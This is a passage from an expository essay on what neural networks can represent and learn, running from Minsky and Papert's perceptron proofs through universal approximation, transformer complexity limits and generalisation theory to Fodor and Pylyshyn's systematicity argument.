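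Both models matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings, but the analogical model matched it much better on the variable endings. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often it had seen particular words, even with regular endings, which a general rule would not explain. Because both comparison models learned from the same data as GPT-J, differences in vocabulary cannot explain the result, though they might have in 1986. But the study compared only one model of each kind, and a system with many narrow rules could behave much like an analogical one. The study also examined only GPT-J's answers, not the computation that produced them, and larger models may behave differently.

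## What can a network of a given shape compute at all?

The past-tense network had no hidden units, so it could not represent some patterns, whatever verbs it trained on. The capacity objection concerns limits of this kind, which hold for every choice of weights. Researchers can establish such a limit by proof but not from a failed training run.

Researchers in the 1960s knew that a perceptron will learn any distinction that some setting of its weights can make. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked that the large literature on perceptrons contained nothing about which distinctions those are. They set out to answer this question, first in that paper and then in a book.

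### The order of a predicate

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied machines that classify black-and-white figures on a grid of squares. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a figure, such as "the figure is connected". The machine first computes a fixed set of partial predicates, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each of which is 1 or 0. It then compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so that the predicate ψ is true of a figure X exactly when

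α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ.

Training adjusts only the weights α and the threshold θ. Without some restriction on the partial predicates, the definition would exclude nothing, because one of them could be the answer itself. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many squares each one may depend on. The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which it can be computed from partial predicates that each depend on at most k squares.

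"At least M squares are black" has order 1, because the machine only has to add up the squares. "Exactly M squares are black" has order 2. If s squares are black, the statement is true when

1 − (s − M)² > 0,

and the machine can obtain s² from single squares and pairs, since the number of black pairs is s(s − 1)/2. Exclusive-or also has order 2, because x + y − 2xy computes it.

Some geometric properties have a surprisingly low order. A solid figure is convex if the square midway between any two black squares is also black, so order 3 is enough. Order 3 is also enough to recognise the outline of a square, although comparing its four sides might seem to need more. But even a predicate of low order can need too many partial predicates to be practical. Minsky and Papert estimated that their examples of order k would need about nᵏ partial predicates, where n is the number of squares in the grid.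 On a 100 by 100 grid, a predicate of order 4 would need about 10¹⁶.

### Why parity has the highest possible order

Minsky and Papert proved that the parity of n inputs has order n, which means that at least one partial predicate must depend on every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Replace the partial predicates with masks. A mask is 1 when every input in a given set is on, so it is a product such as xy. Any function of k inputs is a weighted sum of masks of at most k inputs, as x + y − 2xy is for exclusive-or.
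2. Average over permutations. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change how many are on, so if one set of weights computes parity, the same weights also work after any shuffle. Averaging the weights over all the shuffles gives a machine that still computes parity and has the same weight on all masks of the same size.
3. Count the active masks. When s inputs are on, the number of active masks of size j is s(s − 1)…(s − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial of degree j in s. If no mask has more than k inputs, the whole sum is a polynomial in s of degree at most k.
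4. Count the crossings. The sum must be above the threshold when s is odd and not above it when s is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as s goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k must be at least n.

For four inputs, weights of 1, −2, 4 and −8 on the four sizes of mask work:

| Inputs on | Single inputs | Pairs | Triples | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
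| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −12 | 16 | −8 | 0 |

Each larger mask corrects an error that the smaller ones leave. Without the largest one, the total for four active inputs would be 8 instead of 0.

The weight continues to double at each size. Twenty inputs need more than a million masks, and the largest weight is 524,288 times the smallest. Minsky and Papert proved that this growth is unavoidable for a machine made of masks if it has to leave a fixed gap between odd and even totals. Storing the weights then takes more memory than listing every figure with an even number of black squares. They wrote that this "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction" (quoted in the online guide *reading perceptron book*).

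Combining two easy predicates can also produce a very hard one. Divide the grid into regions A, B and C. "A has more black squares than C" and "B has more black squares than C" each have order 1. But Minsky and Papert argued that when the two are joined by "and", the order grows without limit as the regions grow. Bruce and Easdown (2009), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, amended their proof. Papert thought results like this were a warning about distributed networks, because two tasks may be far harder to combine in one network than to handle separately.

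### Connected figures

Parity has little practical interest, but a vision system might well need to detect whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert first considered machines whose partial predicates each depend on a small area. They drew a long figure with two possible versions of each end. The original figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, and changing both ends separates them again.

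Suppose that changing the left end adds a to the weighted sum and changing the right end adds b. Either change alone must lift the sum over the threshold, so a and b are both positive. No partial predicate depends on both ends, so changing both adds a + b, which lifts the sum even higher. The machine therefore wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. The same argument shows why a single threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or.

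If partial predicates can depend on squares far apart, the proof is harder. Take a block of 2m + 1 rows, and make the first, third, fifth and every other odd row completely black. The figure is connected only if each of the m rows in between contains at least one black square. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₘ be the numbers of black squares in those rows. Averaging over shuffles within each row leaves a polynomial in these numbers, of degree at most k, which is positive when none of them is zero and not positive when any of them is. Now set

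xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))².

At t = 1 the first number is zero, at t = 3 the second is, and so on. At even values of t, none of the numbers is zero. The polynomial must therefore switch 2m times as t goes from 0 to 2m. Its degree in t is at most 2k, so k is at least m. A larger grid has room for more rows, so no fixed order is enough for grids of every size.

On a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join, a machine that tests whether a figure is connected needs partial predicates that each depend on many hundreds of squares. According to *reading perceptron book*, all topological properties need ever larger partial predicates as the grid grows, except those that depend on the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

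Both tasks are easy for a program that works step by step. To compute parity, it reads the inputs in turn and stores one bit, which records whether the count so far is odd. To test connectedness, it scans the grid, and when it reaches a new edge of the figure, it follows that edge all the way round. If it returns to its starting point without touching a square it scanned earlier, the figure has a second piece. The program needs to store only two positions, which takes about 40 bits on a grid of a million squares. Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness is inherently serial, and they wanted a general theory of how much extra machinery is needed to do such a computation in parallel.

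### What the book claimed about more layers

The 1967 paper also considered machines with what is now called a hidden layer, in which each partial predicate is a threshold unit connected to all the inputs. Minsky and Papert showed that such a machine needs only about n hidden units to compute the parity of n inputs. Their design, which counts the active inputs, is the same one that Rumelhart and colleagues' networks learned by backpropagation in 1986.

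Minsky and Papert also pointed out that a hidden layer can recognise any class of figures if it has one unit for each figure in the class. They doubted that this would help with the harder geometric properties. For connectedness, they conjectured that the number of hidden units would approach the number of closed curves that fit on the grid. But they admitted they did not understand these machines very well.

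Minsky and Papert were more dismissive in the 1969 book. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", where "the extension" meant networks with many layers. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was a bad forecast, but they presented it as an intuition for others to confirm or reject, and they allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. None of their proofs about single-layer machines depends on this intuition.

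Minsky later put the result more strongly than the proofs justify. In an interview on Web of Stories, he recalled that the networks of the time could not count, and said that a machine needs internal loops to count. A perceptron of order 2 can recognise whether exactly M squares are black, and a network with one hidden layer can compute parity. Loops are necessary only if a machine of fixed size has to count inputs of any length.

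The 1988 edition reprinted the 1972 text, with its mathematics unchanged, and added a prologue and epilogue about the intended lesson. Papert illustrated its warning about scale by comparing networks to brute-force search programs, which work on small problems but become hopeless on large ones. This claim is about the resources networks need as problems grow, which the best-known theorem in favour of networks does not address.

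### One hidden layer can approximate any continuous function

In 1989 George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the team of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White independently published versions of the universal approximation theorem. They proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units stays within that margin over the whole range.

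With one input, the proof is easy to picture. The unit σ(c(x − a)), where σ is the sigmoid and c is a large number, rises steeply from 0 to 1 near x = a. The difference between two such units,

σ(c(x − a)) − σ(c(x − b)),

is close to 1 between a and b and close to 0 elsewhere, which makes it a bump. The network can put bumps side by side and multiply each one by the value the function should have there. For x² between 0 and 1, twenty bumps of width 0.05 keep the error to about 0.05, because the slope of x² is never more than 2. Forty hidden units are therefore enough.

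With two inputs, adding a bump in x to a bump in y gives 2 on a square and 1 on four arms that extend from it. A second hidden layer can remove the arms by applying a threshold of 1.5. A proof for one hidden layer can instead start by approximating the function with a sum of waves such as cos(3x + 2y). Each wave depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the construction for one input works for it.

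The theorem does not limit the number of hidden units. If each input needs 20 intervals, two inputs give 400 squares and ten inputs give about 10¹³ boxes. The theorem also does not provide a way to find the weights. For on-off inputs, Minsky and Papert had already shown in 1967 that one unit per figure is enough, but they objected that the number of figures is usually far too large.

The approximation also holds only within the chosen range. Beyond x = 1, all the sigmoid units in the example level off, so the network's output does too, while x² keeps rising. A network can match a function as closely as anyone likes on the range where researchers test it and still be far off outside that range.

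### How many units does it take?

Andrew Barron found a class of functions in 1993 for which the number of units stays manageable. He described a function as a mixture of waves and defined a quantity C, which adds up the sizes of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. A smooth function has a small C, and one with many rapid wiggles has a large C. If the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, some network with N hidden sigmoid units has

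mean squared error ≤ (2rC)²/N.

This holds for much the same reason that opinion polls work. If C is finite, the function is a weighted average of a huge collection of simple steps. Averaging N randomly chosen steps gives an estimate whose squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, however large the collection is.

Barron compared this with methods that fix the hidden units in advance and adjust only the output weights, as the perceptron did. Their squared error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/N^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. This is a strong argument for training the hidden layer, because halving the error requires at most about twice as many trainable hidden units, but may require about 1,000 times as many fixed ones when there are 20 inputs.

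Parity is one of the easy functions by Barron's measure, although it has the highest possible order. When s inputs are on, its value is

(1 − cos(πs))/2,

which is a single wave in one weighted sum, so C grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. The difficulty that Minsky and Papert proved came from restricting what each partial predicate could depend on. For other functions, though, C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and then Barron's bound is of little use.

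Depth can also save units. Two rectified linear units can compute a tent,

T(x) = 2 × relu(x) − 4 × relu(x − ½),

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into a second tent gives two peaks, and a third gives four. After 20 layers, 40 hidden units have produced a zigzag with 1,048,576 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer can add at most one bend per unit, so it would need more than a million units to draw the same line. Matus Telgarsky used this function in 2015 to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size.

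The same advantage appears with connectedness, a less artificial example than the zigzag. Suppose some units record which pairs of squares are joined by a black path of at most L steps. Two squares have a path of at most 2L steps if each has a path of at most L steps to some third square, so two more layers can double the length. On a 10 by 10 grid, each doubling takes about a million units, and seven doublings cover every possible path. Seven million units is a lot for so small a picture, but the number grows only as a power of the number of squares, and the network needs only a few extra layers each time the grid doubles in size. Minsky and Papert's discouraging conjecture concerned networks with only one hidden layer.

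### Recurrent networks and Turing machines

A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, whereas a recurrent network can keep taking new inputs. Minsky still doubted in 1990 that weakly structured networks could parse, handle recursion or search a tree of possibilities, because he thought they had no architecture for adequate short-term memory.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A network of 886 units was enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

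The trick is to store a whole stack of symbols in the activity of a single unit. A stack is a pile in which a program can add or remove only the top item. Let q be the unit's activity, with q = 0 for an empty stack, and let b be a symbol that is either 0 or 1. The network performs three operations:

- To add b to the stack, replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the top symbol, compute 4q − 2, and treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.
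- To remove the top symbol b, replace q with 4q − (2b + 1).

Pushing a 1 onto an empty stack gives 0.75, and pushing a 0 on top of it gives 0.4375. Reading the top symbol then gives 4 × 0.4375 − 2 = −0.25, which counts as 0, and removing that symbol restores 0.75. Two stacks can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, one holding the symbols to the left of the current position and the other the symbols to the right.

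The construction depends on unlimited precision. Each symbol takes up two binary digits of q, so a 32-bit number can hold only 16 symbols. Removing a symbol multiplies any error in q by four, so after ten removals the error is about a million times as large. A network with a fixed number of units and a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton, though perhaps a very large one.

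Siegelmann and Sontag also chose the weights themselves. Their result refutes the claim that no recurrent network can handle recursion. But Minsky was complaining about networks with little built-in structure, and their network has a lot of it.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Researchers later asked the same questions about language models. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers with a fixed number of layers. They assumed that the number of bits in each value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so a million-word input would need a small multiple of 20 bits per value. They proved that such transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

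A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of threshold units can solve it with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer, and a number of units that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The proof translates a transformer into such a circuit. Each transformer layer multiplies, adds and compares numbers of limited precision, which a few layers of threshold units can also do, so a fixed number of transformer layers becomes a fixed number of circuit layers.

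Parity is in TC⁰, since one hidden layer of about n units is enough. It is harder to follow five cups through a long series of shuffles and report where each one ends up. Most researchers believe this task is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can do it in a single pass for every length of input, however it is trained. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Minsky and Papert had suspected such a trade-off between parallel and serial work in 1967.

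Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit by giving the transformer a loop, in which each word it writes becomes part of its next input. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, it can write the running answers 1, 1, 0, 1, each of which depends only on the previous answer and the next digit. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved, for a slightly modified transformer, that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to simulate any finite automaton, including one that follows the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of practical computation.

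Extra layers help too. In 2025 the same two researchers showed that a model can track the cups and determine the connectedness of a network of points if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The doubling of paths shows why this is plausible, and why the earlier limit may matter less in practice than it seems. If each doubling takes a fixed number of layers, a model with enough layers for 20 doublings could in principle follow about a million shuffles. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, a fixed model must fail at some length, but the theorem does not give that length, and many models fail at much shorter lengths because of what they have learned.

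### Which sets of documents can an embedding return?

An embedding-based search system represents each document and each query as a list of numbers, all of the same length. It scores each document by its dot product with the query and returns the k highest-scoring documents. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) connected this method to known results in learning theory. They showed that the length of the lists, called the dimension, limits how many different sets of k documents the system can return.

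A retrieval system that works in two dimensions represents each document as an arrow on a page. Many systems give all their arrows the same length, so the tips lie on a circle. A query is a direction, and the two documents that match it best are always neighbours on the circle. With 1,000 documents, the system can return only 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs. If four documents lie at the corners of a square, it can never return two opposite corners. A single straight line can't compute exclusive-or for the same geometric reason, since it would have to separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

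More dimensions make more sets available. In four dimensions, if the arrows can differ in length, a system can return every pair of documents, however many documents there are. To do this, give document number t the list (t, t², t³, t⁴). To ask for documents 2 and 4, use the query (96, −52, 12, −1), which makes the score equal to 64 − (t − 2)²(t − 4)²:

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
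| Score | 55 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 55 |

The query ranks its two target documents first, and every other pair has a query that does the same. The same method can return any set of k documents in 2k dimensions. With fewer dimensions, once there are enough documents, there is always some set of k that no query can return.

The numbers quickly become impractically large, as they did for parity. With 1,000 documents, some scores are sums of terms in the trillions, yet the right document's score may be only 1 higher than a wrong one's. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, so rounding would erase the difference.

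Weller and colleagues built a test set called LIMIT to probe this weakness with very simple queries, and even state-of-the-art embedding models failed on it. They reject the common assumption that better training data and larger models will overcome such failures, and call for methods that do not represent each document as a single list of numbers. Dimension alone can't explain every failure, though. If a query has only two right answers and the embedding has hundreds of dimensions, exact arithmetic would allow the system to return both, so the failure must come from limited precision, training, or both.

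## If a network can represent a function, will training find it?

The perceptron's training rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist, so showing that a perceptron can represent a function is nearly enough to show that it can learn it. Networks with hidden units have no such guarantee. Training may take too long to find suitable weights, or many other weights may fit the training examples equally well, most of which would give wrong answers on new cases. The early debate often treated these problems as one, although a theorem such as universal approximation shows only that suitable weights exist.

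### Training three units can be as hard as a puzzle

In 1987 Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has weights that produce the right output for every training example. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most researchers believe none exists. Judd's problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. But his networks had irregular connections, and the number of hidden units grew with the number of inputs, so the difficulty might have come from their unusual design.

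Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), proved that training is NP-complete even for a very simple network, with two hidden threshold units and one output unit. They showed that a fast way of training it would also solve a puzzle called set splitting, which involves dividing a list of items into two sides so that none of several given groups of those items falls entirely on one side.

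Suppose there are three items, and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes a training example with only that input on and the answer 0. Each group becomes an example with its members on and the answer 1, and the input 000 also has the answer 1. These weights fit all six examples if the output unit computes "and":

| Input | Required answer | h1 = [−x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −0.5] | h2 = [3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −0.5] |
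|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit h1 rejects items 1 and 3, and h2 rejects item 2, which solves the puzzle. Neither unit can reject a whole group. If h1 rejected both 100 and 010, the weights on x₁ and x₂ would both be below −0.5. Their sum would be lower still, so h1 would also reject 110, whose correct answer is 1. Blum and Rivest added six more examples, using three extra inputs, to stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way.

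They left open whether the theorem holds for sigmoid units, though Judd had covered these in his own networks. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, by Mikkel Abrahamsen and colleagues, later showed that the general problem of reaching a given total error is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect both problems to be harder than any in NP. If they are, there isn't always a short proof that suitable weights exist.

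People kept training networks despite these results. The theorems imply that any method will do badly on some sets of examples, but the hard sets encode puzzles, and ordinary data may be much easier. The theorems also apply to a network fixed in advance. With a third hidden unit, the example above is easy, because each hidden unit can reject one item. In general, one hidden unit for each example with the answer 0 is enough, and anyone can write down the weights without searching.

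Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or input code might make a hard problem easy. In their example, the output unit computes the exclusive-or of two hidden units and the inputs can take three values, which again makes training NP-complete. Let u and v be the sums that the hidden units compare with zero. The hidden units disagree when u × v is negative, and multiplying out u × v gives only single inputs and products of two inputs. A single threshold unit that receives these terms can therefore fit the same examples, and linear programming, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, finds its weights quickly. For 20 original inputs, that unit needs 230 inputs.

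### Ten examples for every weight

Making a network larger helps it fit the training examples but also lets it fit more wrong functions. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, calculated how many examples a network needs before a good training score is evidence that it will do well on new cases, assuming that those cases come from the same source as the training examples.

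Their argument uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points to which a network can give every possible pattern of answers. A threshold unit with two inputs can produce all eight patterns on three points that don't lie on a line. It can't produce all 16 patterns on any set of four points. On the corners of a square, for example, it can't produce exclusive-or. Its dimension is therefore three, which equals its number of weights if the threshold is counted as a weight. For a network of N threshold units with W weights, Baum and Haussler proved that the dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN), where e is about 2.718. If a network fits far more examples than its dimension, it could not have fitted every possible pattern of answers to those examples.

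They showed that, to get at most a fraction ε of new cases wrong, roughly

(W/ε) × log(N/ε)

examples are enough, if the trained network gets all but ε/2 of them right. With fewer than about W/ε examples, any method of training a network with one hidden layer will sometimes fail on some kinds of data. Without the constants and the logarithm, this gives a simple rule. For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1, so a network needs about ten examples for each weight. Baum and Haussler credited this rule to the engineer Bernard Widrow and wrote that it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

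NETtalk had 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections, so the rule of ten examples per connection requires 183,200 examples. Each letter of a word is one example. If common words average about five letters, the 1,000 training words provided about 5,000 examples, or roughly one for every four connections. With the theorem's own constants, the requirement would be about 60 million examples. However, Baum and Haussler thought these constants were much too high, and they proved the theorem only for threshold units.

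The larger NETtalk, which scored 77% on the full dictionary after the same training, had 27,480 connections. By the rule, it should have needed about 119,000 examples, more than 20 times as many as it had. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which has to cover the worst possible data, because English spelling is far more regular than that. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did find that NETtalk generalised better the more words it learned, as the rule predicts. In the 1990s, theorists derived bounds that depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. These may explain why networks with fewer examples than weights can generalise, and why weight decay helps.

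### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, argued that the shortage of data would defeat general-purpose networks on hard problems. Imagine training the same network on many different sets of examples and recording its predictions for one new case. Its average squared error, leaving out any noise in the answer itself, is

(average prediction − correct value)² + average of (prediction − average prediction)².

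The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Suppose the correct value is 10. A rigid network trained on three sets of data predicts 6, 7 and 8. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is about 0.7, for a total error of about 9.7. A flexible network predicts 4, 10 and 16. Its predictions average 10, so it has no bias, but its variance of 24 makes its total error larger.

Geman and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks. They trained networks on 100 points from either side of a wavy boundary. When the boundary was sharp, 15 hidden units did best. When they made the answers near the boundary uncertain, a single hidden unit did best. They also trained networks on 200 handwritten digits after flipping a fifth of the pixels at random. A network with only four hidden units performed best after about 100 training steps. After that, it kept improving on its training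 digits but got worse on other digits.

In theory, a network that grows slowly enough as data accumulate will approach the best possible performance on any task. Geman and colleagues argued that, for a task such as reading every legible style of handwriting, a large enough training set would never exist in practice. They concluded that designers have to build in the important structure, and they thought finding it was a more basic problem than learning. They also classified digits by looking up the most similar stored images. This method performed as well as a trained network when they measured similarity by counting the pixels that differed. It did significantly better when they measured how much one image had to be distorted to match the other, because this measure already treats small shifts and changes of slope as unimportant.

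Geman and colleagues were right that building structure into a network helps. Image networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position need far fewer examples than networks that must learn each position separately. Yann LeCun was already using such networks to recognize digits. But Geman and colleagues were too pessimistic about data, and they expected variance to keep rising as networks gained more weights.

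### Networks that can memorise and still generalise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one. Ordinary image networks still learned all the training labels. On new photographs they were no more accurate than chance, since the random labels had no relation to the images. With the correct labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly, although they had many more weights than training examples.

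This is a serious problem for bounds like Baum and Haussler's. A bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples is the same for the correct and random labels. Since it must allow for 90% errors on the random labels, it is too loose to be useful for the correct ones.

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern they called double descent. As a network grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as Geman and colleagues expected. The error peaks at about the size where the network can just fit every training example, then often falls again as the network grows further.

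A model with one training example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, but noise has changed the answer in the example to 1. If the model has one input, which is 0.1 in the example, its weight must be 10 to fit. For a new case where the input is 1, it predicts 10. Now add a second input, which is 1 in the example and 0.1 in the new case. Many pairs of weights fit the example, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest pair, about 0.1 and 1. The prediction for the new case is now about 0.2. The larger model fits the same noise but has a much smaller error on the new case.

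Double descent is consistent with the division of error into bias and variance, which is simple algebra. It shows that variance can fall when a model has more weights than it needs, because the training procedure tends to reach some of the many solutions rather than others. In the digit experiments of Geman and colleagues, variance dipped in the largest networks, which they attributed to incomplete training. The dip may have been an early sign of this effect, but their results can't show whether it was, because they stopped training each network at its best point.

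Theorists still disagree about how much of this needs a new explanation. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that older theory can explain double descent and the fitting of random labels, as long as it is applied to the kinds of solutions a model favors rather than to the number of its weights. A flexible model with a mild bias toward simple solutions can fit noise and still find a simple pattern when there is one. On this view, Geman and colleagues were right that networks need a bias, but the bias need not exclude any function or come from a designer's knowledge of the task.

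In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues write that networks train and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. They want a "learning mechanics" that predicts average behaviour instead of proving worst-case bounds. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly and simple laws relating performance to scale. They see complexity as the main obstacle, not opacity, because researchers can record every weight and every change to it. Their paper is a forecast, though. They admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice and that engineers found most training methods by trial and error.

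### Why transformers struggle with parity

Parity separates the three problems. A transformer can represent it, as David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 by choosing the weights by hand. Very few examples can be enough to identify a parity function. For example, if the answer is the parity of some subset of three inputs, and 100 gives 1, 010 gives 0 and 001 gives 1, the subset must be the first and third inputs. For more inputs, solving a set of simple equations finds the subset quickly. Recurrent networks learn parity easily by gradient descent, but transformers have persistent trouble with it, and those that learn it for short inputs usually fail on longer ones.

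In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attributed the difficulty to a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of inputs that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all possible settings of the inputs. Average sensitivity is n for the parity of n inputs and 1 for a function that copies the first input. It grows only as the square root of n for a function that reports whether most inputs are on.

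A transformer's attention takes weighted averages. In an equal average of 1,000 inputs, changing one from 0 to 1 moves the result by only 0.001. A transformer can make such a small difference decide its answer by using layer normalisation, which divides a set of values by their standard deviation (plus a tiny constant). If the standard deviation is also about 0.001, the difference grows to about 1. But if a slight change in the weights raises the standard deviation to 0.02, the difference grows only to 0.05, and the transformer may give the wrong answer.

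Hahn and Rofin proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes a highly sensitive function, even a tiny random change to its weights is likely to alter its answers substantially when inputs are long enough. Good solutions therefore occupy very small regions of the possible weights, which gradient descent may miss. This also explains the failure on longer inputs, because slightly wrong weights may work on inputs of length 20 but fail at length 200.

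They tested the theory on small transformers with 4 to 30 inputs, measuring how much a small random change in the weights disturbed the output. With each added input, this disturbance rose by about 0.05 for parity but by only 0.0018 for the majority function. When they trained transformers on parity with 25 inputs, the disturbance jumped at the moment the error fell to zero. It stayed small even at about 300 inputs if the transformer wrote out the running parity, which keeps each step's sensitivity low.

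The theorem concerns very long inputs and transformers that use the whole input at once, whereas most language models use only the words so far. It also describes where the solutions lie, not the path that training takes. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki studied that path in 2025 for the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. A guess that includes nine of the right ten inputs agrees with the correct answer in exactly half of all cases, the same as a completely wrong guess, so training gets almost no sign that it is close. Kim and Suzuki proved that gradient methods need a very large number of steps if they are given only final answers, but that a simple transformer can learn the task in one step if training also supplies the intermediate parities.

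However, more supervision does not always help. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reviews the research on parity and examines another task that transformers can represent but often fail to learn. A language model is given a graph with several arms leading out from a centre, and has to write out the arm that ends at a given point. Only choosing the arm requires a search. After that, the model can follow the links one by one. In standard training, the model sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one, so it can learn to follow links without learning to choose an arm. The same kind of model could learn the task when the training was changed.

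## Can a network represent structured thoughts?

Nobody judges a theory of the mind by how well it computes parity. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, applied the capacity objection to something people do all the time, which is to combine the same ideas into different thoughts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
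2. The explanation is that mental representations have parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. The two thoughts have the same parts in different places.
3. Networks of associated units have no such parts.
4. A network therefore either leaves systematicity unexplained or merely implements a system of symbols, in which case it offers no new theory of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first premise by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals were systematic too, since it would be odd if a creature could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but never the one in which the triangle is larger.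 They had no experiments to cite for the claim about animals and said they were "prepared to bet" on it.

They chose systematicity because it is harder to deny than the older claim that people can, in principle, understand infinitely many sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected that claim, pointing out that people soon get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

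For the second premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape. Its expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and a single rule (from "P and Q", write "P") covers every such expression. The second machine is a network with one node for "A and B", another for "A", and a connection between them. The label on the first node mentions A, but the node has no part that means A, so the designer has to wire each inference separately. Such a network might infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" but not from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". Fodor and Pylyshyn held that no mind has gaps like this.

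They did not think distributed representations would help. A pattern over 100 units has many physical parts, but it may still be a single symbol if none of those parts has its own meaning. Giving the network separate features for "John as lover" and "John as loved" would not help either, because these would be no more closely related to each other than either is to "has a handle".

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as an account of how brains implement symbols. They observed that people who model molecules don't claim to have a new geology that does away with rocks and rivers. Brian McLaughlin, who defended their argument alongside Fodor, still presented it as a dilemma for connectionists two decades later in *Systematicity redux*.

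### An argument that rules out too much

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, Chalmers (1990) pointed out that the argument makes no exception for networks that implement symbol systems. Everyone in the dispute agreed that such networks are possible. If the third premise held for all networks, even these would lack meaningful parts, which is false. Chalmers compared the argument to a proof that life cannot arise on any planet, whose author, when reminded of Earth, says she meant every other planet. Any change to the premise that exempts implementations may exempt other networks too.

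He argued that the mistake was in extending the argument from single units to patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example used one unit for each concept, and they said that nothing would change if each concept were a pattern over many units. They reasoned that such a pattern can lack meaningful parts, but their conclusion follows only if it must lack them.

This is a good criticism of the proof, but it does not provide a network that has the parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, by Eric Lormand, accepts that the argument fails but maintains that the connectionists' counterexamples do not refute the conclusion. Connectionists had doubts too, and in 1988 Smolensky wrote that it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for high-level cognition.

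### "John loves Mary" in four units

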